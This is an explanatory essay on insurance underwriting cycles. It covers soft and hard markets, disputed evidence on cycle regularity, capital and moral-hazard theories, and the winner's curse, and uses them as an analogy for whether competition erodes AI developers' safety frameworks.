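# Insurance underwriting cycles and the erosion of AI safety standards under competition

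## What are underwriting cycles, and why compare them with AI safety standards?

Underwriting means deciding which risks to insure, on what terms and at what price. Insurers are stricter about this in some years than in others. In a soft market, cover is easy to get and premium rates are flat or falling. In a hard market, rates rise, terms tighten and cover is harder to find. Markets alternate between the two in what is called the underwriting cycle, though economists dispute how regular the swings are. In some soft markets, insurers compete so hard that they sell cover for less than they should expect it to cost, and the losses become apparent years later.

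Companies that build advanced AI also have to decide how much to spend on caution while under pressure from rivals. Insurers have made similar decisions for much longer, and their accounts eventually show how much each mistake cost. Insurance is therefore a good source of evidence on whether competition reduces caution and what prevents this.

### How an insurer earns money

An insurer has to forecast its largest cost, claims, when it sets the price of a policy (the premium), whereas a furniture maker knows what a table cost before selling it. The customer pays the premium at the start, but the insurer pays claims as they fall due. In long-tailed insurance, such as liability cover, it may still be settling them five or ten years later.

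The insurer sets aside part of the premium as a reserve, its estimate of what it still owes on policies it has already sold, and invests that money in the meantime. Two ratios summarise the insurer's results. The loss ratio divides the cost of claims by the earned premium, which is the premium for the period of cover that has already run. The combined ratio adds the insurer's expenses to the cost of claims. Total CSR's *Insurance Glossary* explains that a combined ratio under 100% means the insurer made money on the insurance itself, before counting investment income.

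Visible Alpha's *Gross Written Premium (GWP)*, another industry glossary, defines the loss ratio by claims paid, while US regulators also count the claims an insurer still expects to pay and the cost of settling them. The two definitions give very different results for a new batch of liability policies, because the insurer has paid hardly any claims yet.

US property and casualty insurers earned $719 billion in premium in the first nine months of 2025, according to their filings with the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. Claims and the cost of settling them came to $492 billion, a loss ratio of 68.4%. Other expenses were $189 billion, leaving an underwriting gain of about $38 billion. In the same months of 2023, the loss ratio was 78.3% and the industry lost $30 billion on underwriting. Between the two periods, earned premium grew by 18% while claims grew by only 2%.

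Industry totals don't show what happens to a single year's policies, so here is an invented example. An insurer sells a year's worth of liability cover for $100 million and spends $28 million on commissions, salaries and other expenses. The table follows those policies, in millions of dollars.

| | End of year 1 | End of year 3 | End of year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium earned | 100 | 100 | 100 |
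| Expenses | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Claims paid so far | 12 | 40 | 70 |
| Reserve for claims still to pay | 55 | 33 | 14 |
| Estimated total cost of claims | 67 | 73 | 84 |
| Loss ratio | 67% | 73% | 84% |
| Combined ratio | 95% | 101% | 112% |
| Underwriting result | +5 | −1 | −12 |

At the end of year 1 the insurer has paid $12 million and estimated the other $55 million. If that reserve is one-tenth too low, the insurer's whole profit is gone. Insurers and analysts call later revisions to the estimate loss development, and here they add $17 million. The extra cost appears in the insurer's published accounts in the years when the insurer recognises it, combined with the results of newer policies. By the end of year 6 the insurer may have sold five more years of cover at the same price.

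The insurer has held tens of millions of dollars for several years, and the investment income from that money might turn the small loss of year 3 into a profit. A combined ratio a little over 100% therefore doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake. A ratio of 112% is harder to explain away, but the table doesn't show what went wrong. The insurer may have underpriced the policies to win business, even though its own data pointed to claims of $80 million when it sold them. Or $67 million may have been a sound forecast, and the insurer was unlucky because courts then began to award much larger sums. The accounts would be identical in both cases, so anyone who wants to blame competition for an insurer's losses has to tell them apart.

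### The soft market of late 2026

*Understanding the Current Underwriting Cycle* (Holzheu and Finucane, 2021) describes how each kind of market leads to the other. Holzheu and Finucane are economists at Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). In their account, insurers cut rates to gain market share until profits shrink and some withdraw. With less competition, rates rise and underwriting becomes stricter. The prospect of better profits then draws in new capital, and competition increases again. They were writing in a hard market, after global commercial rates had risen by 22% in the last quarter of 2020 and by 18% in the next.

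By late 2026 the market was soft. Global commercial rates fell by an average of 5% in the third quarter, the ninth quarterly fall in a row on the insurance broker Marsh's index. Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, reported the figure and noted early signs that rates were steadying. The first fall, of 1%, came in the third quarter of 2024 (Marsh, *Global Insurance Market Index*), and the eighth came in the second quarter of 2026 (Marsh, *Global commercial insurance rates fall 6% in Q2 2026*, 2026).

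Nine falls sound more dramatic than they are, because they can't simply be added together. Guy Carpenter's *Global Insurance Market Index* (2021) explains that the index measures the change in price at renewal, and most commercial policies renew once a year. A customer who renewed in the third quarter of each year and got the average change would have seen cuts of 1%, 4% and 5%, a total of about 10% since 2023. A single renewal at the peak of the hard market could have raised the same customer's price by twice as much.

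The averages also cover very different markets. Property insurance rates fell furthest, by 10% worldwide in the third quarter on Marsh's index. Willis, another broker, reported a steeper fall of 14.5% in the second quarter for large and complex property risks in its own portfolio, compared with 8.4% a year earlier. Owners of such property often split their cover among several insurers, and prices fell by about 23.4% where five or more took part, according to Insurance Journal's *Large Commercial Property Rates Drop 14.5% in Q2* (2026). Willis called the decline in North American commercial property rates the sharpest in a decade (Evans, 2026, *NA commercial property insurance rates fall the most in a decade*). British commercial rates fell by 8% in the third quarter, and Kenning (2026) counted eleven quarterly falls there in *UK commercial softening approaching three year mark*.

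The soft market of 2026 is real, but it is mostly confined to large customers and property, and smaller American businesses have seen little of it. Marsh's index skews toward large accounts, as Insurance Journal's *Rates in Review* (2025) points out. The Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers surveyed the US market across all sizes of customer and found that premiums fell by an average of just 1.3% in the third quarter. Premiums for large accounts fell by 3.1%, while commercial motor premiums rose by 6.7%, their sixty-first quarterly rise in a row, according to Hemenway's *Commercial Property Premium Decreases of 6.2% Drive Overall Soft Q3* (2026). In a pricing survey by WTW, the parent company of Willis, US rates rose by 0.5% in the second quarter, compared with a 3.8% rise a year before. Only large accounts got cheaper in that survey, for the first time since 2017, according to Insurance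 Journal's *WTW, Ivans Reports Signal More Commercial Rate Moderation* (2026).

Falling rates alone don't show whether these prices are too low or have merely come down from very profitable levels, because that depends on the price relative to the claims an insurer should expect. A second WTW survey gives a better indication by subtracting the estimated growth in claims from each change in rates. It uses data from insurers in specialty lines, the unusual or hard-to-place risks that they cover in London, Bermuda and parts of the US market. Actuarial Post's *Specialty insurance rate softening accelerates* reports that, on this measure, rates rose by about 50% between 2017 and 2023 and had lost about 65% of that gain by July 2026. That would leave them about 17% above their 2017 level, which is only weakly reassuring because 2017 came at the end of a long decline. Insurance Journal reported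 in August of that year that global renewal rates had fallen for 17 consecutive quarters.

Casualty insurance is mainly liability cover and so long-tailed. According to the same survey, casualty rates rose by 6% at the July 2026 renewals. WTW put the growth in claims at 8%, so the apparent rise was in effect a cut of about 2%. An insurer can therefore report higher prices every year while those prices fall further behind claims, and it will take years to learn whether the 8% estimate was right.

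Good weather has helped keep the competition going. Insured losses from natural catastrophes were $92 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than a quarter below the ten-year average of $128 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Fall to Lowest 9-Month Level Since 2019* (2026). Marsh's head of placement, John Donnelly, said that a quiet US hurricane season had contributed to good results and so sustained the supply of cover. Some of the profit that insurers are now competing away therefore came from luck. At Lloyd's of London, the marketplace where many specialty insurers trade, rates fell by 6.7% in the first half of the year. Lucas (2026), in *Lloyd's rates fell 6.7% in H1*, noted that the headline combined ratio there still looked fine while the underlying one was rising.

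### What this has to do with AI safety

Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 they have been publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will then apply. A framework typically covers a few kinds of harm, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. For each one, it describes a level of capability that would call for more protection and the measures the company will take before it releases a model that has reached that level. Developers adopted the first of these policies voluntarily and can rewrite them, as several have.

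Following a safety framework costs a developer money now. It takes staff and computing power, it can delay a release by weeks, and the safeguards may make the product refuse things customers want. In return, the developer lowers the chance of an accident or misuse that may come late or never. An insurer that insists on an adequate premium makes much the same trade-off. It loses customers today in return for protection against claims that are uncertain and years away.

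Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and one tests for six weeks while the other tests for two. If nothing goes wrong in the first year, the quicker company has more customers and no visible penalty, like the insurer in the table with a combined ratio of 95% at the end of year 1. An outsider can't tell from that year whether the company found a more efficient way to test or simply tested less. Similarly, an insurer that quotes a low price may know something about the customer that its rivals don't, or it may just be optimistic. But an insurer, unlike a developer, has to record a reserve for losses that have not yet arrived, and investors can watch it revise that figure.

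The fear that AI safety standards will fall the way insurance prices do in a soft market combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim behind the comparison is that competition loosens standards. For insurers, this means that pressure from rivals leads them to charge less than the costs they could have expected. Lower premiums alone don't show this, since the risk may have fallen too. Likewise, an AI developer that drops a test has probably lowered its standards if it did so because a competitor was about to release a model, but not if the test turned out to be useless.

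Another claim is that some firms resist competitive pressure. An insurer can refuse to match a price it thinks is too low and lose the customer. If some insurers do this and survive, it matters what allows them to, and whether an AI developer could have the same protection. It also matters what their restraint achieves, since the customer usually finds cover elsewhere.

The last claim is that something later restores the standards. Without that recovery there would be a decline rather than a cycle, yet this claim is the easiest to take for granted. Insurers that have charged too little eventually have to pay out on those policies, and the losses push them to raise prices or withdraw. Nothing guarantees that AI developers face similar pressure. Competition could loosen their standards, as it lowers insurance prices, with no hard market to follow. Even in insurance, the correction usually comes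 after the losses, so if AI had a dependable correction, we still wouldn't know how much harm people would suffer first.

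## Do insurance markets really move in cycles, and what turns them?

Insurance markets alternate between soft and hard, but nobody has found a reliable way to predict the turn, and economists still disagree about what causes it. In the 1980s many economists believed that insurance profits rise and fall in a regular cycle of about six years. Emilio Venezian found such a pattern in American data in 1985, and two years later Cummins and Outreville found a cycle in ten of the 13 countries they examined, using data from 1957 to 1979. Later work has mostly refuted the idea that the cycle is regular enough for a soft market to end roughly on schedule.

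### The arithmetic of a regular cycle

The evidence for a regular cycle comes from a simple regression. It estimates how a market's result in one year (its loss ratio, for instance) depends on the results of the two years before:

result this year = c + a × (last year's result) + b × (result two years ago) + surprise

Economists estimate the fixed numbers c, a and b from past data. Usually a is positive, because good years tend to follow good years. If b is negative, the result from two years ago pulls the other way. When that pull is strong enough, which happens if a² + 4b is less than zero, the market doesn't just drift back to its average after a surprise. It swings past the average and then returns. The length of a full swing is:

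period in years = 360° ÷ arccos(a ÷ (2√(−b)))

Here arccos means the angle, in degrees, whose cosine is the number in brackets.

Boyer, Jacquier and Van Norden (2012), in *Are Underwriting Cycles Real and Forecastable?*, ran this regression on US data for 1967 to 2004, allowing for a steady trend. They estimated a at 0.94 and b at −0.40. These estimates imply a cycle because a² + 4b is negative (−0.72). The angle whose cosine is 0.94 / (2√0.40) = 0.743 is 42°, which gives a period of 360 / 42 = 8.6 years.

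The swings these coefficients describe fade quickly. Suppose a surprise pushes the market's result 10 points above its usual level. The next three years would be 9.4, 4.8 and 0.8 points above it, and the three after that 1.2, 1.4 and 0.9 points below. By the seventh year the result would be within a quarter of a point of normal. So even if the regression is right, the market keeps swinging only because new surprises keep hitting it. Cummins and Outreville's American coefficients, 0.90 and −0.77, give a longer-lasting swing with a period of 6.1 years, but they come from only 23 annual figures, which cover fewer than four cycles.

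### The statistical attack

Boyer and colleagues calculated the 8.6-year period to show that such an estimate proves little. When they replaced the trend with a third year of past results, the estimate rose to 10.9 years. They then asked how often someone who knew nothing about insurance would find a cycle using this method.

Suppose all we know about a and b is that the market is stable, meaning that the effect of any surprise eventually fades. Stability requires that b > −1, a + b < 1 and b − a < 1. The pairs that meet these conditions fill a triangle on a graph, with an area of 4. The pairs that also imply a cycle lie below the curve b = −a²/4, in a part of the triangle with an area of 8/3. A pair drawn at random from the triangle therefore has a two-in-three chance of implying a cycle. Boyer and colleagues counted the results of earlier studies and found cycles in 80 of 134 data series,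 or 60%, which is slightly less than the 67% expected from random draws.

That comparison proves less than it seems to, because random draws from the triangle represent ignorance about the coefficients. Regression estimates from data with no cycle wouldn't scatter evenly across the triangle.

Every regression that Boyer and Owadally (2015) collected in *Underwriting Apophenia and Cryptids* had a positive a, and only one random pair in three has both a positive a and a cycle. Compared with that one-in-three chance, finding cycles in 66% of their larger collection of 194 series looks like decent evidence. They answer that nobody disputes the positive a, and if we take it as given, the chance of a cycle goes back to two in three.

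Boyer and Owadally's better evidence comes from testing the published estimates one by one. Of 98 regressions that came with enough detail, 69 implied a cycle, but they could distinguish the two coefficients, taken together, from chance in only 21 of those. The test is conservative and the data series are short, so a regression that fails it may still describe a real cycle. They accept this, and conclude that the data can't establish either the presence or the absence of regular cycles.

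Forecasting is a more practical test, since a regular cycle should help an insurer predict future results. Boyer and colleagues tried eight ways of extracting a cycle from US results and used each to forecast the years from 1981 onwards. The best had a typical error of 4.32 points one year ahead, compared with 4.42 for a plain regression on past results that didn't try to identify a cycle. Five of the eight methods did worse than the plain regression, and none did significantly better. The same methods usually worked on simulated data with strong cycles, so any regular cycle in the US results is probably small.

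Mildenhall (2018), in *Where Is The Insurance Cycle?*, found the same problem with US premiums as a share of national income. The two-year regression fitted the past well but predicted nothing. Mildenhall argues that such a regression will fit almost any series that keeps returning to its average.

### Markets that alternate without a timetable

Even so, soft and hard markets do occur. Boyer and Owadally accept the industry's looser use of the word "cycle", as long as it doesn't imply a predictable rhythm. Mildenhall prefers to call the swings volatility. Grace (2021), in *Loss Ratio Dynamics*, looked for papers since 2012 that defend regular cycles and found none.

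Grace instead models the market as jumping between distinct states. In US data for 2001 to 2020, the loss ratio averaged 59% in one state and 70% in the other. The low-loss state lasted about nine quarters at a time and the high-loss state less than three, which is far too short to be a soft market. One jump in the loss ratio came in the quarter of Hurricane Katrina, in 2005, so the method may be detecting catastrophes more than price wars.

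In *A Reexamination of Excess Returns and the Underwriting Cycle*, Browne, Hoyt and Marais (2022) studied US insurers quarter by quarter from 1970 to 2021. In their view, hard and soft markets lead to each other much as Holzheu and Finucane describe, but the cycle has no fixed length. They cite a 2016 model by Henriet, Klimenko and Rochet in which prices reverse direction at irregular intervals. In that model, hard markets are shorter on average than soft ones, unless customers' demand barely responds to price.

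Boyer and Owadally report that Wang and colleagues found in 2010 that prices and profits rise faster in hard markets than they fall in soft ones. The two-year regression can't capture that difference, because it treats rises and falls alike. A good explanation of the cycle therefore has to account for both a long decline and a sudden rise, and each of the leading theories explains one better than the other.

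### Old data and slow procedures

Venezian attributed the cycles to insurers setting prices by extending past costs into the future. Feldblum, in *Underwriting Cycles and Insurance Solvency*, adds up the delays this involves. An insurer gathers at least two years of claims and allows three more months for them to develop. It spends a month or two processing the data, then another six months analysing them and filing new rates with the regulator. The new rates apply for a year. As a result, the typical claim used to set the price may be three years older than the typical claim the price has to cover.

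When costs start to climb, prices lag behind and insurers lose money. They raise rates to catch up, and keep raising them after costs have steadied because the old data still show a shortfall.

Cummins and Outreville argued that a cycle could appear even if insurers forecast as well as possible. Regulators take time to approve rates, policies come up for renewal only at intervals, and annual accounts mix policies sold at different prices, so a single surprise takes a couple of years to show up fully in the published results. But Venezian (2002), in *Empirical Analyses on the "Underwriting Cycle"*, found that their regression doesn't match this theory. In the theory, a surprise affects the next two years and then vanishes, while the regression describes an effect that fades gradually. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a cycle of six to eight years.

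Slow data can explain why an insurer fails to notice that its costs are rising, but not why it would notice and cut prices anyway. Feldblum says American liability insurers did this in the early 1980s. Their actuaries could see the trend, but the companies were reluctant to adopt the rate increases the actuaries recommended and gave customers discounts from the official rates. Mildenhall points out that commercial insurance is regulated more lightly than personal insurance yet has a more pronounced cycle, so slow regulators aren't a convincing explanation either.

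### Interest rates

The premium an insurer needs depends on how much it can earn by investing that premium. To pay a claim of $100 in five years, it needs about $78 today if its investments return 5% a year, but only $62 if they return 10%. A rise in interest rates of that size can therefore lead competing insurers to cut premiums by about a fifth without any of them making a mistake.

Some insurers went further in the early 1980s, when interest rates were exceptionally high. They cut premiums and accepted poor risks to get more money to invest, which is called cash-flow underwriting. Browne and colleagues describe the result as a price war, which hurt the industry badly in the liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s. Over the whole period they studied, a real interest rate one percentage point higher was associated with an underwriting return 0.83 percentage points lower. But the relationship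 reversed in the last quarter of the sample, which includes the years of near-zero interest rates after the 2008 financial crisis.

Interest rates explain soft markets better than hard ones. A fall in rates from 10% to 5% would justify raising that $62 premium to $78, but it wouldn't give the insurer a reason to turn away a customer willing to pay $78. Yet in hard markets customers often struggle to find cover at any reasonable price. In *Insurance Cycles*, Doherty and Garven (1995) offer a way to connect interest rates to these shortages. They show that rate changes affect an insurer's capital as well as its underwriting profit, and affect some insurers much more than others.

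### Capital that is costly to replace

Capital is the owners' money, which pays claims if premiums and reserves fall short. An insurer can only sell as much cover as its capital will support. Suppose it needs $1 of capital for every $2 of premium. With $100 million of capital it can take in $200 million of premium, but after losing $20 million in a hurricane it can take in only $160 million. If most insurers suffer losses at once, customers compete for the remaining cover. Many of them can't go without insurance, so prices jump.

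The standard references for this theory are Winter (1994), *The Dynamics of Competitive Insurance Markets*, and Gron (1994), *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets*. The theory depends on new capital being slow or expensive to raise, since otherwise investors would end the shortage within weeks. Gron tested it against the theories about lags, which imply no systematic link between the industry's capacity to sell cover and its profit margins. Unexpected falls in capacity generally led to higher prices and profits in data on four kinds of insurance.

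US hard markets have also come during or soon after low points in the industry's capital. Gron and Lucas (1998), in *External Financing and Insurance Cycles*, compared that capital with its five-year average. By this measure, capital reached low points in 1969, 1974 and 1984, and hard markets came in 1969–70, 1975–76 and 1985–86.

Gron and Lucas then looked for evidence that insurers have unusual trouble raising money, and found little. When insurers announced a sale of new shares, their share price fell by an average of 1.1%, compared with 2–3% for industrial companies. Yet insurers raised surprisingly little outside money. New shares and debt made up only 4% of the increase in their capital in 1976, and about a third in 1985. Insurers seem to have rebuilt their capital mainly by keeping their profits, which prolongs a hard market.

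So either outside capital is more expensive than it looks, perhaps because the insurers with the worst prospects never tried to sell shares, or something else drives the price rises. Gron and Lucas suggest that after large losses, insurers may expect future claims to cost more, which would raise prices even if capital were plentiful. But higher expected costs don't explain why cover becomes scarce, so they don't abandon the capital theory.

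Dicks and Garven (2018) suggest why investors might hesitate just when profits look best. After a catastrophe, insurers know how much they have lost, but investors can't tell the damaged companies from the sound ones and so have reason to be wary of them all.

Browne and colleagues also favour the capital theory, although one of their results conflicts with it. If scarce capital raises prices, underwriting returns should be higher when the industry has less capital, but over the full 52 years returns were lower when capital was scarce. Browne and colleagues attribute this to customers paying more for a financially stronger insurer. The expected pattern was clear only between 1983 and 1995, a period that includes the liability crisis.

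That is consistent with a theory that matters mainly in emergencies. *Capacity Constraints and the Dynamics of Underwriting Profits* (Higgins and Thistle, 2000) similarly found a cycle in US data for 1934 to 1993 during periods of restricted capacity, and no sign of one at other times.

The capital theory therefore explains hard markets well but the worst soft markets poorly. Once capital is plentiful again, competition should bring prices down to the expected cost of claims and expenses plus a normal return. Below that level, an insurer's owners would do better to invest their money elsewhere. They can't withdraw it overnight, and a company with staff to pay may accept thin margins for a while. But selling cover for less than the expected claims needs a further explanation, such as moral hazard (taking more risk because others would bear part of the loss) or the winner's curse (the winning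 bidder tends to be the one who most underestimated the cost).

### How a soft market ends

Insurers can lose money on underwriting for a long time without any lasting correction. Browne and colleagues found that shareholder-owned US insurers, taken together, made no underwriting profit in any quarter from the 1980s into the early 2000s. Investment income can make up for such losses, and a company that expects its rivals to give up first has a reason to keep accepting them.

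In Feldblum's account, some of those rivals have to fail before prices recover. Aggressive insurers cut prices to grow, and established companies respond by cutting theirs below the cost of the extra business. Weaker firms fail. The survivors then care more about profit than market share, and rates rise. The failure rate among US insurers did peak at about the right times, at 1.0% in 1975 and 1.4% in 1985. Browne and colleagues also found that underwriting returns were 0.42 points lower for each additional insurer forced out of business in the same quarter. They read this as support for the idea that enough insurers must leave before the market turns. But low returns also cause failures, so the correlation can't show which comes first.

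A simulation study, *An agent based model of the automobile insurance market*, shows that a market can turn without insurer failures or shocks. Every insurer in the model has enough capital and stays solvent, but prices still move in cycles because competition is imperfect and insurers set prices by rules of thumb. The simulation doesn't show how often real markets turn this way.

Mildenhall expected the next hard market to need a trigger. This could be an extremely large loss of a familiar kind, above $200 billion, or a smaller one that nobody expected and that changed insurers' view of the risk. Natural catastrophes in the first nine months of 2026 cost insurers less than $100 billion in total. Capital has also become easier to raise, which Mildenhall thought would reduce the effect of catastrophes on prices. Ducoulombier, writing for EDHEC business school's climate institute, finds it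 persuasive that abundant new capital is pushing insurance prices down even as hazards grow. If so, a shock would have to be larger than before to produce the same shortage of capital.

Part of the correction in insurance is automatic, because an insurer that charged too little still owes the claims. The timing of the price response is much less certain, and prices often seem to respond only after a catastrophe, a wave of failures or a sudden change in expected costs. Likewise, AI safety standards that loosened under competition wouldn't tighten again just because enough years had passed. Even the automatic part of the correction would work only if a developer that skipped a necessary test faced consequences that kept growing until it could no longer ignore them.

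## Why would an insurer sell cover below its expected cost, and why do others follow?

An insurer may sell cover below its expected cost because its owners will bear only part of any losses, or because it has underestimated the claims. In *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, Harrington and Danzon (1994) developed both explanations for American liability insurance in the early 1980s, when premiums fell for years before the crisis of 1985–86. They also explained why sound insurers might then cut their own prices. Their data fitted the explanation based on owners' incentives better than the one based on mistakes, but both can apply in the same market.

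### Owners with little to lose

The owners of an insurance company have limited liability, so if claims exceed the company's assets, they lose the company but don't have to pay the rest. They keep the profit in good years and leave part of the cost of a very bad year to other people, which creates moral hazard.

Owners have more reason to be careful if their insurer has a high franchise value, which includes its reputation and the profit it expects from renewals. The insurer loses both if it fails. Renewals can be valuable because an insurer often spends more on finding and checking a new customer than it earns from them in the first year, and recovers the money later. A new company starts without the many thousands of such customers that an established one may have.

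Harrington and Danzon combine these incentives in a formula for what the owners can expect to gain by selling a year's policies:

V = qm − C(q) − [1 − F(p + k)]A

- V is the owners' expected gain, ignoring interest.
- p is the premium for each policy, and k is the capital the owners put in for each policy.
- q is the number of policies the company sells, which falls as p rises.
- m is the owners' expected margin on each policy, after claims and the cost of capital.
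- C(q) is the cost of running the company.
- F(p + k) is the probability that the company can pay its claims, so 1 − F(p + k) is the probability that it fails.
- A is the company's franchise value.

Limited liability enters the formula through the margin:

m = E[max(p + k − x, 0)] − (1 + T)k

Here x is the average claim per policy, E is the expected value, and T is the extra cost of tying up a dollar of capital. The amount left for the owners can't fall below zero, so once claims have used up the premium and the capital, any further rise in claims costs the owners nothing. Selling more policies doesn't remove the uncertainty about x, because a change such as more generous court awards would raise claims across all the policies at once.

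Suppose the insurer raises its premium slightly. It earns more on each policy it still sells but loses some customers. It also has more money to pay claims, so it is slightly less likely to fail. The benefit of being less likely to fail is proportional to A, so an insurer with more to lose charges a higher premium. It also holds more capital. If A were zero, the owners wouldn't put in any capital, because each dollar would cost them more than a dollar and they could never get back more than one dollar.

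A simple case shows how far below cost the price can go. Leave out capital and running costs, and suppose that claims come to 80 per policy with probability 0.9 and 200 with probability 0.1. The expected cost is then 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 200 = 92. An insurer that charges a price p between 80 and 200 usually makes p − 80 on each policy. In the bad case it fails and its owners lose their franchise value, which we can write as a for each policy sold (a = A/q). Selling is worthwhile for the owners if:

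0.9 × (p − 80) − 0.1 × a ≥ 0, which means p ≥ 80 + a/9

| Franchise value per policy | Lowest price worth charging | Claims left unpaid in the bad case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 120 |
| 54 | 86 | 114 |
| 108 | 92 | 108 |
| 120 | 93.3 | 106.7 |

Owners with no franchise value would accept any price above 80. At 85, each policy loses 7 on average, but the owners expect to gain 4.5 because other people will bear 115 of the claims in the bad case. The lowest price owners would accept reaches the expected cost of 92 only when a is 108, because they would then lose exactly as much from a failure as they would leave others to pay.

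The last row of the table also depends on Harrington and Danzon's assumption that owners can't add money after the claims arrive. Otherwise, owners who stood to lose 120 would rather pay the missing 106.7 themselves. (The main results need only that adding money then costs more than adding it earlier.) If owners could always rescue the company at no extra cost, the lowest price would stop rising at 92. The prices below 92, which are the ones that matter for underpricing, would stay the same.

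### Insurers close to failure

An established insurer's franchise value can fall quickly after heavy losses, because the insurer may no longer expect to survive long enough to collect the profit from its renewals. If franchise value falls from 108 per policy to 18, the lowest price the owners will accept falls from 92 to 82, although expected claims haven't changed. Harrington and Danzon call this "going for broke".

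Bohn and Hall (1999), in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, describe the choices of a company in this position. It needs cash to keep operating. Investors will demand a very high return, if they invest at all. The company could sell some of its assets, but regulators would probably notice. Or it could sell more policies, perhaps for less than they will cost.

Selling a policy is a way of borrowing from the customer. If P is the premium, C the insurer's expenses, r the interest rate and L the claims it will pay a year later, a competitive price satisfies:

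(P − C)(1 + r) = expected L

An insurer that takes a premium of $100 and spends $25 on expenses has in effect borrowed $75 from its policyholders. At 5% interest, it repays an average of $78.75 in claims. An ordinary lender would charge a nearly bankrupt company far more than 5%. Policyholders mostly don't, because state guaranty funds will pay most of their claims if the insurer fails. Bohn and Hall describe the owners' incentives as "heads-I-win-tails-somebody-else-loses". In the extreme case, the company has no hope of recovery and uses new premiums to pay claims on earlier policies, as in a Ponzi scheme.

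In the working paper that preceded this study, Bohn and Hall (1997) found that more than a third of failed insurers had increased their premium income by over 50% in the two years before they failed. The growth was stronger in long-tailed insurance, where insurers hold premiums longest before paying claims, as we would expect if companies were borrowing from policyholders to survive. But Bohn and Hall started from companies that had failed and looked back, so they can't rule out that rapid growth caused the trouble. The stronger growth in long-tailed insurance could also reflect honest mistakes, which take longest to show up there.

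The Australian insurer HIH is a clearer case. It was already a large seller of public liability cover when it began cutting prices to gain market share in the 1990s. By the end of the decade, industry figures showed that the market was unprofitable, but HIH kept its prices low because it needed cash to meet mounting losses, and it eventually collapsed. The GIRO Working Party's *Winner's Curse* (2009), a report by British actuaries, treats HIH as an extreme example of the winner's curse, but HIH is a better example of going for broke, because it knew its prices were too low and needed the money anyway.

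### Winning because of a mistake

Owners who have plenty to lose can still underprice, because customers tend to choose the insurer with the most optimistic estimate. Suppose five insurers each estimate the claims on a policy whose true expected cost is 100. Each insurer's estimate is right on average, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10. If each insurer charges its estimate and the customer chooses the lowest price, that price will usually be below 100.

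The GIRO Working Party quantifies the effect. The lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the mean. The winning price therefore averages 100 − 1.163 × 10 = 88.4, and the winner loses 11.6 on the average policy even though none of the five insurers is biased. The winning price would average 94.4 with two insurers and 84.6 with ten. The average loss is proportional to the standard deviation.

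Experienced bidders can correct for this in advance. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) describes the reasoning for an ordinary auction, in which the highest bid wins. Winning implies that the other bidders valued the item less, so a bidder should lower its own estimate and bid less. An insurer has to raise its estimate instead, because the lowest quote wins. Before quoting, it should ask what claims it would expect if it learned that all four rivals had quoted more. If all five insurers add 11.6 to their estimates, the winning price averages 100 and the curse disappears.

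Thaler (1988), in *Anomalies*, points out that the winner's curse can't occur if every bidder is rational, but that calculating the best bid is difficult. Insurers may instead find the best bid by trial and error. If the same five insurers compete for years, each finds that its policies cost more than it expected, and raises its prices until it breaks even.

That correction becomes too small when more competitors arrive. If five more insurers enter and all ten add 11.6 to their estimates, the winning price averages only 96.2, so the market is underpriced again even though the original five haven't changed how they set prices. The GIRO Working Party suggests that a changing number of competitors could in theory produce an underwriting cycle by itself. Harrington and Danzon expected new entrants to make the worst mistakes because they have had the least time to learn. They also thought such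 mistakes were especially likely in the early 1980s, when the cost of claims was changing too fast for past results to be a good guide.

An insurer that raises its prices on its own gains less than it might expect. In one of the working party's simulations, four insurers compete and one raises its prices by 10%. Its market share falls from 25% to 8%, and its loss ratio improves from 78.1% to 75.3%. The ratio would have fallen to 71.0% if all its customers had stayed, but it loses much of its good business, and the customers who stay are mostly those whose claims it has underestimated the most.

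The effect is weaker when a customer needs several insurers to share a large risk. If a policy needs three insurers and all receive the same price, the third-lowest quote sets that price. With five bidders, the third-lowest estimate is the middle one, which averages 100.

It is harder to establish how large the curse is in practice. The working party took real quotes for British household insurance and simulated a price comparison website on which the cheapest always won. The average loss ratio rose from 60% with one insurer to 97% with 39. Mistakes probably explain only part of this increase, since some insurers have lower expenses and can afford to charge less. Customers also don't always choose the cheapest policy. In the working party's survey of 33 insurance brokers, only a third said they always placed business with the cheapest insurer.

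More than half of the brokers also said that the highest quote for a risk was typically 50% to 100% above the lowest. In the example with five insurers, the gap would average only about 26%. A standard deviation of 10% may therefore be too small for much of the market, although some of the gap may come from insurers that quote a very high price when they don't want the business.

### Why sound insurers follow

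If a sound insurer didn't match rivals that sell cover at a loss, it would lose customers and the profit it expected from their renewals.

Suppose an insurer normally charges a customer 100 a year and pays claims averaging 92. Ignoring expenses, it makes 8 a year, and it expects to keep the customer for five years. A weak rival now offers the same cover for 85. The customer will leave unless the insurer matches this price, and would then be too expensive to win back. Matching loses 7 a year while the low price lasts and makes 8 a year afterwards. Over the five years, the insurer makes 25 if the low price lasts one year and 10 if it lasts two. If it lasts three, the insurer loses 5 and should have let the customer go.

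An insurer that matches a rival's low price is therefore betting that prices will recover soon. It can know exactly what its claims will cost and still choose to charge less. Franchise value discourages owners from gambling with the company, but in this situation it can also push prices down, because part of it comes from renewals and is worth protecting even at a temporary loss.

Harrington and Danzon's model only partly supports this argument. In the model, an insurer is certain to follow its rivals' prices down only if its capital stays fixed. The model also covers a single year, so the point about renewals is an informal addition. Harrington and Danzon note that an insurer is more likely to cut prices if it can offer the discount only to customers who would otherwise leave.

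Small companies have the strongest reason to start a price war. Feldblum, in *Underwriting Cycles and Business Strategies*, imagines that an insurer can undercut everyone and take the whole market's profit for one year, after which competition eliminates profit for good. At a discount rate of 10%, a company with half the market would give up the equivalent of 5.5 years of the whole market's profit, so it leaves prices alone. A company with 2% of the market would give up only 0.22 years' worth and gain almost a full year's. Real customers don't all switch at once, but the difference in incentives remains. New entrants also don't have to cut prices for existing customers, because they have none.

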